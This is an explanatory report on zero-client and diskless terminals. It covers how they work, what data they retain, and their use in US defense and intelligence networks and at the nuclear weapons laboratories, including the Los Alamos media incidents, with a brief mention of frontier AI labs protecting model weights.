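# Zero clients and stateless terminals in classified networks, trading firms and frontier AI labs

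## What is a zero client, and what stays on it when the session ends?

A zero client is a small desktop terminal that shows the screen of a computer running somewhere else, usually in a server room. It decodes the screen images that arrive over the network and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. It has no general-purpose operating system, so users cannot install programs on it, and it has no disk for their files. US defense and intelligence agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories and some financial firms have used such terminals, or similar diskless machines, for more than twenty years, reasoning that a thief can take little from a device that stores no files.

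Companies that build the most capable AI models have a newer reason to consider the same equipment. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in ordinary files. The weights and the code are enough to run the model. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it, and can then train away the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copy. Weights stored on a laptop can leak, so the labs would rather keep them on servers where staff can work with them but cannot take them away.

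### One session, from switch-on to disconnection

HP's *PCoIP Zero Client Firmware Administrators Guide* (2023) describes a session in detail from the manufacturer's perspective. PCoIP, short for PC-over-IP, is a remote display protocol, which carries screen images to the terminal and input back from it. HP's terminals run it on a single purpose-built chip.

When the user switches on the terminal, it starts its firmware, the program stored permanently on the device, and shows a menu with a Connect button. The user puts a smart card into a reader. HP has tested the Defense Department's common access card and the token for SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information. The terminal then contacts a connection broker, a server that matches each user to a remote computer.

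Before the user logs in, the terminal checks the broker's certificate, a digital proof of identity, against certificates in its own store. An administrator can set the terminal to refuse a broker it cannot verify, warn the user but let them connect anyway, or skip the check. HP ships the terminals set to warn, with an empty certificate store, so a site that wants to block impostor servers needs to install its certificates and choose the strictest setting before the first login.

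After the broker authenticates the user, it offers the desktops that person can use. These may be virtual desktops, which run as virtual machines on a shared server, or remote workstations, which are full physical computers in the server room with an add-in card that compresses the display image. Small installations can skip the broker and pair one terminal with one workstation, in which case HP recommends putting matching certificates on both.

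The terminal's menu then disappears and the remote desktop fills the screen. From then on, the remote computer runs the programs, holds the files and draws the picture. Intel's *Teradici Delivers High Performance Virtual Workstations*, a 2020 marketing brief about the company that created PCoIP, describes the picture as a stream of pixels encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher. By the brief's figures, ordinary office work needs 100 to 500 kilobits per second on average, and a graphic artist with two displays needs about 10 megabits per second.

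The terminal handles keyboards and mice itself and sends keystrokes and mouse movements to the remote computer. If the administrator has permitted a USB drive or printer, the terminal instead passes its connection through to the remote computer, which treats the device as if it were plugged in there. Otherwise, a "USB device not authorized" notice appears for about five seconds.

Intel's brief also claims that, because PCoIP transfers only pixels, an "air gap" separates the secured network from the terminal. That is too strong, because an air gap means no connection exists, and here a two-way connection that also carries USB traffic stays open all day.

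The user disconnects by pressing a button on the terminal or, where the administrator allows it, a key combination, which brings back the menu. The desktop session can keep running, and the user can pick it up at another terminal. If the network fails, the terminal can show a "Network connection lost" notice over the most recent picture after two seconds without traffic. The picture stays up until the connection returns or the session times out. HP's 2023 firmware can also restart the terminal after every disconnection if an administrator turns that option on.

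### Five kinds of endpoint

An endpoint is the device a person sits at to reach a network. Vendors use "thin", "zero" and "diskless" loosely, so four practical questions distinguish the types better than the names do.

| Endpoint | Where do programs run? | Where does the user's data sit? | Which ports work? | What survives a power cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick client (an ordinary desktop or laptop) | On the device | On its own disk, and on servers | All, unless an administrator blocks them | Everything on the disk |
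| Diskless PC | On the device, under an operating system that it loads over the network | On servers | All, unless an administrator blocks them | Firmware and its settings |
| Thin client | Mostly on a server | On servers, with some local flash memory | Depends on the settings | A reduced operating system, user settings, anything else in flash |
| Zero client | On the remote computer | On the remote computer | Keyboard and mouse, plus whatever the administrator permits | Firmware, configuration, certificates, logs |
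| Thin-on-thick (an ordinary PC that only shows a remote desktop) | On a server, though the PC can still run its own | On servers, though the PC's disk can take copies | All, unless an administrator blocks them | Everything on the disk |

Thin clients and zero clients look alike on a desk but differ in their flash memory. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2020) for its Wyse 3040 thin client lists 8 gigabytes of flash that stores the operating system and user settings. Programs can write to it in normal operation, and it keeps its contents without power. A thin client may behave just like a zero client when locked down, but that depends on how well it is locked down.

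A diskless PC runs programs in its own memory, so during a session it holds the document itself, while a zero client holds only a picture of it. The PC loses the document when the power goes off.

Thin-on-thick is the arrangement to watch for, because an auditor may count it as a terminal. The user sees a remote desktop, but it is displayed on a full computer with its disk and ports in place. The National Security Agency used this arrangement at its Hawaii site. PCoIP programs also install on ordinary laptops, and the protocol sends pictures to whatever machine is at the other end, so using it does not guarantee that the machine cannot keep anything.

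The wider term "stateless endpoint" covers any device that keeps no user data after the session ends or the power goes off, whatever its hardware.

### "No operating system, no storage, no memory"

ClearCube, a Texas manufacturer, says in *Zero Clients* that the devices "effectively have no (zero) OS, session memory, or storage". Carahsoft, which resells its products, writes "zero—or close to zero". ClearCube's claim is more accurate for some of these three features than for others.

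"No operating system" is fair if it means no Windows or Linux, but the terminal still runs software. HP's firmware draws menus, checks certificates, accepts upgrades and can serve a web page for administrators. "No storage" is accurate only for the user's documents, because the device does have storage of its own. "No memory" is wrong as stated, because a terminal has to hold a picture in memory to decode it, as ClearCube's own engineering documents confirm.

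That paperwork is the volatility statement, a letter in which a manufacturer lists the kinds of memory in a product and what each keeps when the power goes off. Security officers ask for one to decide whether a device that has handled classified information can go out for repair, move to another room or stay in an unlocked office. In *Letter of volatility (LOV)*, a message to a mailing list for federal Apple users, Sanders (2010) passed on advice that some sites require vendors to certify that only the hard drive holds data after power-down. A request to Apple had to include a serial, part or model number because the answer depends on the exact hardware.

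ClearCube's *Statement of Volatility* (2026) divides a zero client's memory into two kinds. Working memory (RAM), including the processor's cache, holds customer data while the terminal runs and loses it when the power goes off. Non-volatile memory, which can't be removed from the terminal, keeps the embedded system that runs the device, the configuration and the diagnostic logs after power-off. A password-protected web page shows the configuration and logs, and administrators can turn that page off.

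HP's guide fills in what "configuration" can amount to:

- network settings and the addresses of servers, including a list of recent ones if the administrator turns that feature on
- certificates, among them any that pair the terminal with a particular workstation
- up to 50 registration codes for desktops in Amazon's cloud
- in the automatic-login mode, a user's name, password and domain

Most of these items would help an intruder map the network, and the last is a working credential, but none is a document that anyone was working on. Automatic login is available, but a site that handles secrets has no good reason to use it.

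Statements for thin clients are much more detailed than ClearCube's letter. Dell's statement for the Wyse 3040 lists five memory components, down to 256 bytes that hold the serial number and network address, and records whether software can write to each. Its statement for the Wyse 5470 adds whether the user can reach each component and how to clear it. HP's *Appendix H Statement Of Volatility*, for the t730 thin client, warns that a battery may keep some RAM powered after someone unplugs the machine, and that makers of flash memory typically quote about ten years of data retention. ClearCube's letter covers dozens of products in two pages, puts zero clients in the same paragraphs as fiber converters, and rests on the manufacturer's word alone.

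Teradici tells government buyers on a sales page that when a session disconnects the terminal "is no longer classified", and that employees need not worry about locking doors. ClearCube's letter does not support this claim, because it ties the erasure of RAM to power-off, and a terminal sitting at its menu after a disconnection still has power. Recovering an old screen image from that memory may well be impractical, but the officials who accredit the room decide whether a device counts as classified. Switching the terminal off, or turning on HP's restart option, takes little effort and addresses most of the problem.

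### What the US standard asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this kind of equipment in control SC-25, "Thin Nodes", of Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Under the control, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-25*, an organization should "employ minimal functionality and information storage" on components it specifies. According to the guidance, using diskless nodes and thin clients reduces the need to secure every endpoint.

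No standard NIST baseline, the starting set of controls for a system, requires SC-25. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact, and one privacy baseline. CSF Tools doesn't list SC-25 in the industrial-control versions either. All four NIST baselines also omit two related controls: SC-41, on access to ports, and SI-14, on systems that keep nothing between uses. A civilian agency can therefore run a high-impact system on ordinary desktops and still match the baseline, although it can add SC-25 when it adapts the baseline to its own risks.

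NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems, including classified networks, unless the officials in charge of those systems approve them. Owners of such systems choose their controls under a separate instruction, the Committee on National Security Systems' *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). NIST's baselines have to suit every kind of federal system, and many of those have no use for terminals, so the blank row does not mean that NIST thinks thin nodes work badly.

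### Which threats does the terminal address?

Nearly all technical descriptions of zero clients come from companies that sell them, so what follows is a judgement about the design, which is weaker evidence than measured losses would be.

The design protects best against loss and theft. Someone who steals a zero client from an office gets no documents, email or source code, because none were ever on it. The thief does get whatever remains in non-volatile memory, but an administrator can make that nearly useless by keeping passwords off the device and revoking its certificates.

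The terminal helps against an insider who copies files to removable media only if someone has configured it to block copying. Carahsoft advertises models with up to six USB ports, and a DVD reader as an accessory. HP's *Release Notes* for the terminals list a known fault in which Windows sometimes has trouble displaying the contents of a memory card, which shows that a card in the terminal can reach the remote desktop. ClearCube accurately says that IT "can lock the device" against copying, though a later administrator can change that setting. The terminal has two advantages over a PC: an administrator can set the rule for many terminals from one console, and the user has no local disk on which to collect files first.

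Ordinary malware needs an operating system that a zero client does not have, so the device is much harder to infect. Carahsoft calls zero clients both "immune" to viruses and "largely impervious" on the same page. The second description is more accurate, because firmware is software and has had flaws of its own. More important for daily work, when an employee opens a malicious attachment, the malware runs on the remote desktop with that employee's access.

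A zero client does not stop insiders from photographing, writing down or remembering whatever they are allowed to see on the screen. How much this matters depends on the secret. A new training method might fit on one screen, but a model with a trillion weights, shown two thousand numbers at a time, would fill 500 million screens, too many to photograph with a phone.

The terminal also doesn't protect against an attacker who is already in the data center or a malicious administrator there. If anything, it increases the damage they could do, because files that used to sit on a thousand desktops now sit in one server room, behind one set of brokers and one group of administrators. Their security depends on the controls on that room and those people.

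## How do defense and intelligence networks use zero clients?

The Defense Department keeps information of different classifications on different networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, SIPRNet carries Secret information and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. A computer connected to two of them could spread malware to the more sensitive network or leak secrets to the less sensitive one, so for years the department gave people a separate computer for each network they used.

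In 2004, one intelligence analyst might use up to 11 networks, according to Chen (2006) in *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin*. Alliances added to the total because defense intelligence typically kept a separate network for each ally, as Network Computing's *Reason To Share* reported. In the mid-2000s, Ryan Durante managed the Defense Intelligence Agency's terminal program from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) in Rome, New York. In *Desktop System Streamlines Analysis Work*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, he gave the example of an analyst with six computers under the desk, each needing its own copies of Windows and Office. Every network also needed its own routers, switches and administrators. US Pacific Command already ran 13 networks and had to add another, but its wire trays had no room for more cable.

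Durante said the program's most important advantage was having fewer computers and monitors on each desk. He also valued the security of a terminal that stores no data, but the main reasons for the purchase were to reduce clutter, cabling and cost.

### One terminal for each network

The more conservative way to reduce the equipment on a desk is to keep a separate device for each network but make each one small. ClearCube's *How to Access SIPR and NIPR from One Workstation* describes a chassis that holds up to eight zero clients and a switch that lets them share one keyboard, one mouse and one set of screens.

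Each terminal has its own cable to its own network and its own session with a computer there. When the operator selects SIPRNet, the switch connects the keyboard, mouse, screens and smart-card reader to the SIPRNet terminal. The NIPRNet session can keep running, but it receives no keystrokes.

Separate hardware and cables keep the networks apart. No program on the desk can reach two of them, and a flaw in one terminal's firmware gives an attacker no direct route to the others. The shared devices are the weak point because a keyboard with a little memory, for example, could pick up data from the SIPRNet terminal and deliver it to the NIPRNet terminal after the operator changes over. The switch has to block such paths, and buyers rely on a certificate from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US government program that certifies commercial security products. ClearCube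 says its switches meet version 4.0 of NIAP's requirements, which cover leakage between ports and isolation of shared devices such as the keyboard and mouse.

ClearCube also describes the networks as air-gapped at the hardware level. The phrase fits better here than in Intel's brief on PCoIP, because the networks have no data connection to each other. An operator can still read a Secret paragraph on one network and type it into an unclassified email on another. ClearCube blames mistakes on the "swivel-chair" desk, which has a keyboard for every network, but it gives no error rates. An operator with one shared keyboard can also lose track of which network is active.

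In October 2004, Eglin Air Force Base in Florida received an early version of this design for 15 engineers who tested software for the F-15 fighter. According to Network Computing's *Government Tightens Desktop Data Security* (2004), each engineer exchanged five PCs for five ClearCube terminals the size of videocassettes. A fiber-optic cable linked each terminal to its own full computer in a rack in another room. The base paid about $2,200 per network, or $11,000 for an engineer with five, while comparable PCs cost about $7,500. Eglin accepted the extra cost because the terminals saved space and helped with emissions rules.

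Each added network increases the price and the number of cables, so the design was a poor fit for Pacific Command, where the wire trays were already full.

### Several networks on one terminal

Pacific Command got the DoDIIS Trusted Workstation, named after the Department of Defense Intelligence Information Systems. Each desk had one Sun Ray, a terminal made by Sun Microsystems, with one connection to a server. The trade press called the Sun Ray a thin client, but it ran no general-purpose operating system and kept no files, so it counts as a zero client. Durante told AFCEA that a Sun Ray cost less than $300 when bought in quantity.

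The server is physically connected to all the networks. It runs Trusted Solaris, an operating system that Sun designed to handle several classifications on one machine. Trusted Solaris labels every file, window and running program, and checks the labels whenever a program tries to read or write. A program labeled Secret cannot read a Top Secret file, and a Top Secret program cannot write into a Secret one. An analyst can have a Secret document and a Top Secret document open side by side on one screen, and the operating system blocks unauthorized copying between them.

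Analysts sometimes need to move a document between levels. A program called the trusted relabeler sends the document to people authorized to approve the transfer, and Defense Department policy requires two reviews before it crosses, Network Computing reported. Durante said that this usually meant two people, that the system kept an audit trail, and that the process was far faster than the alternatives. Staff with a separate terminal for each network must instead use a separate transfer system or have someone carry a disc across.

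The smart card also makes the terminals interchangeable. An analyst who inserts a card at another desk in the same building resumes the session where they left off.

The drawback of the Trusted Workstation is that it relies on software, instead of separate wires, to keep networks apart. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in Trusted Solaris, or an administrator who sets a label wrongly, can expose every network connected to the server. When AFCEA's article appeared, analysts could reach everything except unclassified networks. Durante attributed this to policy rather than technology, because officials were not yet comfortable with connecting unclassified systems. Their caution makes sense, because the unclassified network is the one most exposed to outside attackers, and connecting it would give them a possible way to reach the server that also holds the classified connections. By 2006,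 Chen described the program's aim as access to both classified and unclassified networks from one machine.

### Deployments and plans

The Defense Intelligence Agency went furthest. Its director ordered Trusted Workstations for 80% of analysts' desktops by the end of fiscal year 2007. The other 20% had specialized equipment that would not work with Sun's systems. Network Computing put the total at 25,000 to 30,000 desktops, so the target was 20,000 to 24,000. In May 2006, Chen reported that 10,000 people were using Sun Ray terminals and 8,000 more were due to move by late 2008. That would make 18,000 people after the original deadline, so the program appears to have fallen behind schedule, although the target counted desktops and Chen counted users.

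The terminals went to war zones as well as offices. AFRL's *DoDIIS Trusted Workstation Version 3.2 Installed at Multiple Sites* (2006) lists installations in Baghdad and in Taegu, Korea, and at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois, the Marine Corps intelligence center at Quantico and the Pentagon's intelligence office. Meanwhile, the agency was consolidating servers from about 900 sites into five regional data centers, in Stuttgart, Tampa, Colorado Springs, Hawaii and Washington. This left fewer leased lines to pay for, but a failure or intrusion at any one center would affect many more people.

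Air Force Central Command, which directs US air operations in Southwest Asia, used a similar design from another company, Forcepoint, for a new operations center. The figures here all come from the seller's own *US Air Force Central Command achieves secure multi‑network access*, which reports 1,648 seats with access to six networks from a single monitor. Forcepoint also reports that HP thin clients running its software replaced about 95% of the desktops and that infrastructure power use fell by 22%. The center required 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but Forcepoint doesn't report the availability it achieved.

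The largest proposal came from the Air Force as a whole, which in 2012 was considering thin or zero clients for 1 million users of its unclassified networks, according to Nextgov's *Air Force eyes commercial cloud for unclassified thin client network* (2012). *Air Force to Adopt Thin Clients* (Strassmann, 2012) reproduced some of the requirements from the Air Force's request for information, including support for up to 220,000 SIPRNet users with no more than 75,000 connected at once, a clean desktop at every login and central control of USB ports. At most about a third of the SIPRNet users would be connected at any moment, which suits shared terminals that store no files. A request for information does not commit the Air Force to a purchase, so the million users were planned rather than deployed.

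The U.S. Army began by writing a standard, the Thin/Zero Client Computing Reference Architecture, which set common requirements for terminals at selected bases in the continental United States, with applications, data and processing on servers at each base. *Army publishes IT reference architecture for Thin/Zero Client Computing* (U.S. Army, 2013) presents it as one of five such documents that program managers, architects and engineers must use. The Army expected its wider IT reforms to yield $1.5 billion a year in efficiencies by the end of fiscal year 2015, but it did not say how much of that would come from terminals.

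The Army planned to replace 80% of its 18,000 Pentagon PCs, about 14,400 machines, with zero clients by the end of 2015, Federal News Network reported. The plan began with the Joint Staff, which wanted to stop running its own computers. The Army started a pilot there in April 2013, began full deployment that September, and then tested the system with 250 users, mostly in its own IT offices. Federal News Network expected the biggest saving to come from personnel. The project manager said an administrator could apply a security update once on the servers instead of on thousands of PCs. In the Joint Staff pilot, six administrators supported a group that had needed 20 to 30 people with ordinary PCs. The Army also expected to save about $1 million a year on electricity. The remaining 20% of users kept PCs because their jobs required them.

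The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army both left ordinary computers on about a fifth of desks. A similar change elsewhere would probably need a similar share of exceptions, and they may go to the specialists with the most sensitive work.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, has a system in current use, though its user guide gives no user count. Defense Logistics Agency's *Virtual Desktop* (2025) lists which devices may connect to its virtual desktops, and from where:

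| Device | In an agency office | For telework |
|---|---|---|
| Zero client | Yes, wired | No |
| Agency laptop | Yes, wired or Wi-Fi | Yes |
| Agency desktop | Yes, wired | No |
| Contractor's computer | Yes, Wi-Fi | Yes |
| Employee's own computer | No | Yes |

All five reach the same virtual desktops, so an agency that removes the disk from the office desk still lets an employee open that desktop on a family PC. This brings back the thin-on-thick arrangement, along with any malware already on the PC. Data security then depends on the virtual desktop's settings, such as whether users can copy text or save files to the local machine. The agency also uses its terms loosely. The device it calls a zero client is a Dell Wyse 5070, which Dell sells as a thin client, and the guide's sign-out instructions include shutting down the "Thin Client".

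Most reports of gains come from people who ran these programs or sold the equipment. Durante told Chen that the savings were phenomenal, but gave no figure and said much of the saving was indirect, in administration, power and cooling. AFCEA, Chen, Forcepoint and Federal News Network cite no outside audit, security test or user survey to support these gains. The Army's comparison of administrators comes closest to a measurement, but Federal News Network does not give the size of the group. The figures are good evidence that large organizations could run this equipment and thought it worth expanding, but weak evidence on whether it prevented leaks.

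### The empty terminal in a secure room

Intelligence analysts usually work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. SCIFs control entry, phones and electronic emissions. A terminal that stores no files simplifies several of the tasks of running a SCIF.

The most common reason for using zero clients is secure storage. US rules require staff to lock up classified material when nobody is watching it, unless the room is approved for leaving it out. That includes a PC with classified files on its disk. ClearCube says in *Secure Computers for Dark Sites, SCIFs & Air-Gapped Networks* that one customer used to lock up entire workstations at the end of every shift, unplugging the power, video, network and other cables and reconnecting them for the next shift. The company built that customer a PC with a removable drive,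 so that staff could lock up only the drive. With a zero client, the files are already in a server room with its own locks and guards.

That benefit is greatest when the terminal is off. The Defense Logistics Agency tells staff to lock the virtual desktop and remove their smart card when they leave for lunch, which keeps the session running until they return. On a classified network, the same routine leaves a working terminal connected to a live session. Anyone at the desk still needs a card and PIN, so a site can reasonably let staff lock the desktop at lunch and ask them to power the terminal off fully at the end of the shift.

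Theft is easier to deal with. Durante said that if someone walked out of a SCIF with a Sun Ray under a jacket, the agency would lose only hardware, because the terminal contained no memory. This is largely right, although "no memory" is as imprecise here as in ClearCube's claim.

Disposal depends on what stays in the terminal after power-off. Staff who retire a classified PC can remove the drive, destroy it and reuse the rest. They cannot do that with a ClearCube zero client, because its memory is soldered to the board. The security officer must either reset the device to clear its settings and accept the manufacturer's statement of which memory keeps data without power, or destroy the whole device. At a few hundred dollars for a terminal like the Sun Ray, destroying it is affordable.

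Emissions are the least familiar problem. Processors, screens and cables give off faint signals, which can also travel along telephone lines, power lines, water pipes and grounding wires to where an eavesdropper could pick them up and reconstruct the data. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study and control of these emissions. Fiber-optic cable helps because it carries light through glass, so it gives off no radio signal, picks none up from the cable beside it and does not conduct electricity out of the room.

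ClearCube offers terminals with fiber-only connections and will leave out the wireless radios. The Defense Intelligence Agency's Sun Ray program also ran fiber to the desk. At Eglin, the processors sat together in one room, which is easier to protect than a floor full of desks. A ClearCube marketing director told Network Computing that the signal to the company's terminal radiated no emissions, unlike the network traffic of an ordinary thin client. That claim applies at most to the link, because the monitor and keyboard still give off signals. A classified desk with a zero client may still need shielded equipment or distance from unclassified wiring.

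### Secret work at home

The setups described so far assume a guarded building. For Secret work at home, the government uses an ordinary PC or laptop running SecureView, an operating system that AFRL developed. SecureView shows several networks on one computer, as the Trusted Workstation did, but separates them on that computer instead of on a central server.

SecureView runs a virtual machine for each network. According to the contractor Assured Information Security (AIS, 2015), it depends on Intel processor features that keep each virtual machine in its own area of memory, let SecureView assign a network card to only one virtual machine, and check the startup software for tampering. David DeProspero, the program's chief engineer, describes two setups in AFCEA's *A TITAN Set of Solutions*. In an office, staff plug each network's cable into its own port on the computer, and SecureView routes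 each port to the matching virtual machine. Outside the office, one cable carries all the networks in separate encrypted tunnels.

The tunnels follow a National Security Agency (NSA) program called Commercial Solutions for Classified. The program lets agencies protect classified information with commercial products, provided they combine the products according to NSA's published designs, called capability packages. Data in transit has two independent layers of encryption, one inside the other, so the inner layer still protects the data if an attacker breaks the outer one.

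AFRL's *Secure, Cost Effective Access to Multiple Independent Levels of Security* describes the version for using SIPRNet at home. The user unlocks the computer's encrypted drive, and the machine connects over a commercial internet line. Secret traffic travels through both tunnels to a SIPRNet data center, where a virtual desktop provides the applications and storage. The files stay in the data center, much as they would with a zero client, but the home machine decrypts the traffic and displays the result. It also stores its operating system on disk, which is why it needs drive encryption.

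SecureView has grown steadily since the government first deployed it in 2011. *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government* (Wetsig, 2022) reported more than 16,000 users, twice as many as in 2017, and more than 30 networks or security domains on one workstation at some sites. AFRL planned to add 4,000 more customers by 2023. In 2025, AIS's *SecureView* listed more than 18,000 workstations at over 85 sites. That figure comes from the contractor and counts machines rather than users, so it is hard to compare with the earlier one.

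In January 2025, AIS won a new Air Force contract worth up to $300 million over ten years, in a competition with three bids (Washington Technology, *Assured Information Security wins $300M Air Force recompete*, 2025). HigherGov, a contract database, lists a one-year support order from the same month worth up to $48.8 million, but shows about $40.7 million of that as unfunded when the order closed. The ceilings overstate what the Air Force has committed, but the new long-term contract suggests it was satisfied enough to continue after more than a decade.

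NSA approved new versions of several designs in March 2026. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists version 2.8.0 of the package for mobile access, which adds encryption that should resist quantum computers as an objective, meaning that NSA wants it but does not yet require it. Version 5.1.0 of the package for stored data adds guidance on virtual machines and more ways to restrict a device by location. NSA's *Capability Package & Annex Schedule* shows that the agency had also planned to expand and clarify the rules for unattended devices in this version. Leaving a device unattended is a much bigger problem for a laptop in a hotel room than for a terminal in a SCIF. A separate draft covers devices that keep classification levels apart in hardware.

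NSA writes a classified risk assessment for each package, so outsiders cannot read the official judgment of how well the designs work. Government customers can download current assessments only from JWICS or SIPRNet, or they can ask the agency for a copy.

The burden of running these systems is easier to see. Under its Raise the Bar program, NSA keeps raising its requirements for systems that connect several classifications, and AFRL has to release a new version of SecureView each time. Other Secret-level mobile devices impose similar burdens. In April 2026 the Defense Department sought a phone case that would meet a new rule requiring a wired connection, without the visible external cables and separate devices users had to carry. The request, listed in SamSearch's *Area of Interest (AOI) for Secure Mobile Device Communications (SMDC)* (2026), gave companies two days to respond. Another SamSearch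 notice shows the department buying a license for the only approved encryption product proven to work with its existing gateways and its older laptops, tablets and phones.

Encryption does not stop a relative at home or a stranger in a hotel from seeing the screen, and rules for the highest classifications keep ordinary monitors inside approved rooms. AFRL has tried replacing the monitor with a headset. A virtual reality prototype made DeProspero nauseous, so the team switched to augmented reality glasses, which also let the user see the surrounding room. He told AFCEA that security officials regard removing the physical monitor as the first step toward allowing access to very highly classified networks outside a SCIF.

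## What happened when the US nuclear weapons laboratories went diskless?

Most of the analysts who received Sun Ray terminals read and wrote documents. Going diskless was harder for the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff simulate weapons on powerful computers, exchange data with colleagues at other sites and run machine tools. The laboratories belong to the US Department of Energy, and its semi-independent National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has overseen them since 2000. Between 2004 and 2008, the department set out to remove writable storage from the desks where laboratory staff did classified work. This is the best documented case of research scientists losing local storage, and most of the documents concern Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where the security failures were most public.

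### The plan of August 2000

In 1999 a Los Alamos scientist was found to have copied classified files onto unmarked disks and carried them out of the authorized work areas. The following August, chief information officers from the Energy Department's laboratories and plants met to discuss insiders who might do the same. Network Computing's *Watchdog* (2004) recounts the meeting from a report by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The officers agreed on "media-less" classified computing, at a cost of $10 million to $15 million, and wanted it running before the end of 2000.

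In *POGO Letter to DOE Deputy Secretary McSlarrow, Chairman Barton and Representative DeGette*, POGO's director, Danielle Brian, explained what going diskless would mean. A scientist's desk would hold only a monitor, keyboard and mouse, with no port for copying files. Fiber-optic cables would connect them to the scientist's computer, which would be in a locked vault with the division's other machines. Two people would have to approve the release of any disk from the vault.

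NNSA shelved the plan, and POGO says an NNSA representative feared its effect on morale. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* describes a 2000 memo in which Peter Stockton, then special assistant to the energy secretary, also complained about NNSA's concern for morale. He added that NNSA's alternatives reflected what scientists wanted more than what security required. In 2004 an NNSA spokeswoman said she wasn't familiar with events under the previous administration, and NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, told a House hearing he didn't know why the plan had stalled. The explanation about morale comes only from the plan's supporters, and their accounts are not independent, because Stockton later worked for POGO as a paid consultant.

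In a speech to the department's guards on May 7, 2004 (*Security Police Officer Training Competition*), Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham revived the idea, proposing to move classified desktop computing to diskless workstations within five years. After the move, he said, no insider could carry classified data off a site on physical media, and the remaining disks would stay in central locations under a two-person rule. He also told the department to advance the technology so that staff could do weapons design work on diskless machines by the deadline.

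Nextgov found some critics who thought five years was too long and others who thought it was too short. A market analyst suggested ten years. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the intelligence agencies had made a similar change in the 1990s, after the Aldrich Ames spy case.

### Two missing disks

On July 7, 2004, staff taking an inventory at Los Alamos could not find two Zip disks that were supposed to hold classified material. The Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* reported that the laboratory had already lost track of ten classified disks the previous December. In the same weeks as the July inventory, a laser accident partly blinded a student. On July 16 the director, Peter Nanos, suspended everything except critical work.

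A week later Abraham stopped all work with classified removable media throughout the department. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) set the terms for restarting. Each site had to count its accountable items, the disks and drives that the rules require it to track individually, and recount them weekly. Trained custodians had to keep the items and check them out to users. An independent team had to confirm that these procedures worked, and the deputy secretary had to approve each restart personally.

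Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on nuclear weapons, was back at work after about six weeks. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia restarts CREM operations* (2004), its staff had located and documented some 14,000 items and accounted for all of them. ("CREM" was the department's abbreviation for classified removable electronic media.)

Los Alamos took much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traced the restart in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). Managers sorted 384 activities by risk. Nearly all the low-risk ones, such as administration and unclassified computer work, resumed by mid-August. The most hazardous group, which included work with removable media, resumed between October 2004 and February 2005. Several weapons programs missed interim milestones, but almost all had caught up by the end of September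 2005.

The cost of the shutdown is uncertain because Los Alamos did not record how much time its staff spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million, but GAO judged neither figure accurate. Both estimates also cover the response to the laser accident and other safety problems, so the missing disks caused only part of the cost.

In January 2005 the department announced that the disks had never existed, and a separate FBI investigation supported that finding. Staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to make but did not make, according to a memo by the deputy secretary quoted in The Spokesman-Review. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that two employees had signed an inventory sheet showing the disks without taking an inventory. Nanos said the laboratory had fired both. The NNSA cut the University of California's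 fee for managing Los Alamos to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million (NNSA, 2005).

The 2004 halt therefore showed that Los Alamos had too many disks to know whether one was missing, but it gave little evidence about whether removable disks were leaking secrets. Brooks told Congress that summer that, with tens of thousands of items, it was hard to control each one. NNSA (2004) reported that the department-wide count also found a discrepancy at its own offices in Albuquerque, involving three electronic copies of one classified document.

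Los Alamos's accountable classified media peaked at 87,000 pieces in 2003 and fell to about 4,300 by March 2008, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). About four-fifths of that drop came before the laboratory converted most of its desks. Staff had removed some 50,000 pieces from the inventory by July 2004 and destroyed another 15,000 or so during the shutdown, which left about 20,000 by March 2005. Diskless desks mattered more after that, because they kept people from making new disks. In early 2008 the laboratory still had another 6,500 or so classified pieces that the rules did not require anyone to track.

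### The flash drive of October 2006

On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos County answered a call at the home of a former employee of a laboratory subcontractor. They found a flash drive holding images of classified documents, and more than 200 classified documents on paper. The material came from a project to scan and archive the laboratory's records.

In *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2007), the Energy Department's inspector general told a House subcommittee that the classified computers were already in racks inside a vault-type room, a secured room with alarms and controlled entry. POGO had asked for much of this in 2000. But the computers' USB ports still worked and nobody had locked the racks, according to Friedman, whose staff had interviewed more than 80 people.

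Los Alamos had bought locks for most of its racks after an earlier incident, but managers then decided that racks inside vaults needed locks only if they held removable media. One laboratory manager conceded to Friedman's staff that the locks would have blocked the ports and could have prevented the copying.

The remaining failures had little to do with hardware. System administrators gave unauthorized people physical access to racks. Officials let someone with no need to print use a fast classified printer, which produced double-sided pages in the same format as those the police seized. At least one person was both system administrator and security officer, and so approved their own decisions. The federal office on site had the equivalent of one and a half people for classified computer security and made no physical inspections. Independent inspections normally took place every two years,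 but Los Alamos had gone about four years without one.

The energy secretary had ordered controls on computer ports in 1999, but the department never wrote the order into its computer security policy. In the spring of 2006 the laboratory's information officials discussed by email how easily someone could plug in a recording device and copy files, but they never produced a laboratory-wide fix. POGO complained after the case that NNSA was only then starting to inject glue into USB ports as a stopgap, six years after it had cancelled the plan to remove them from the desk.

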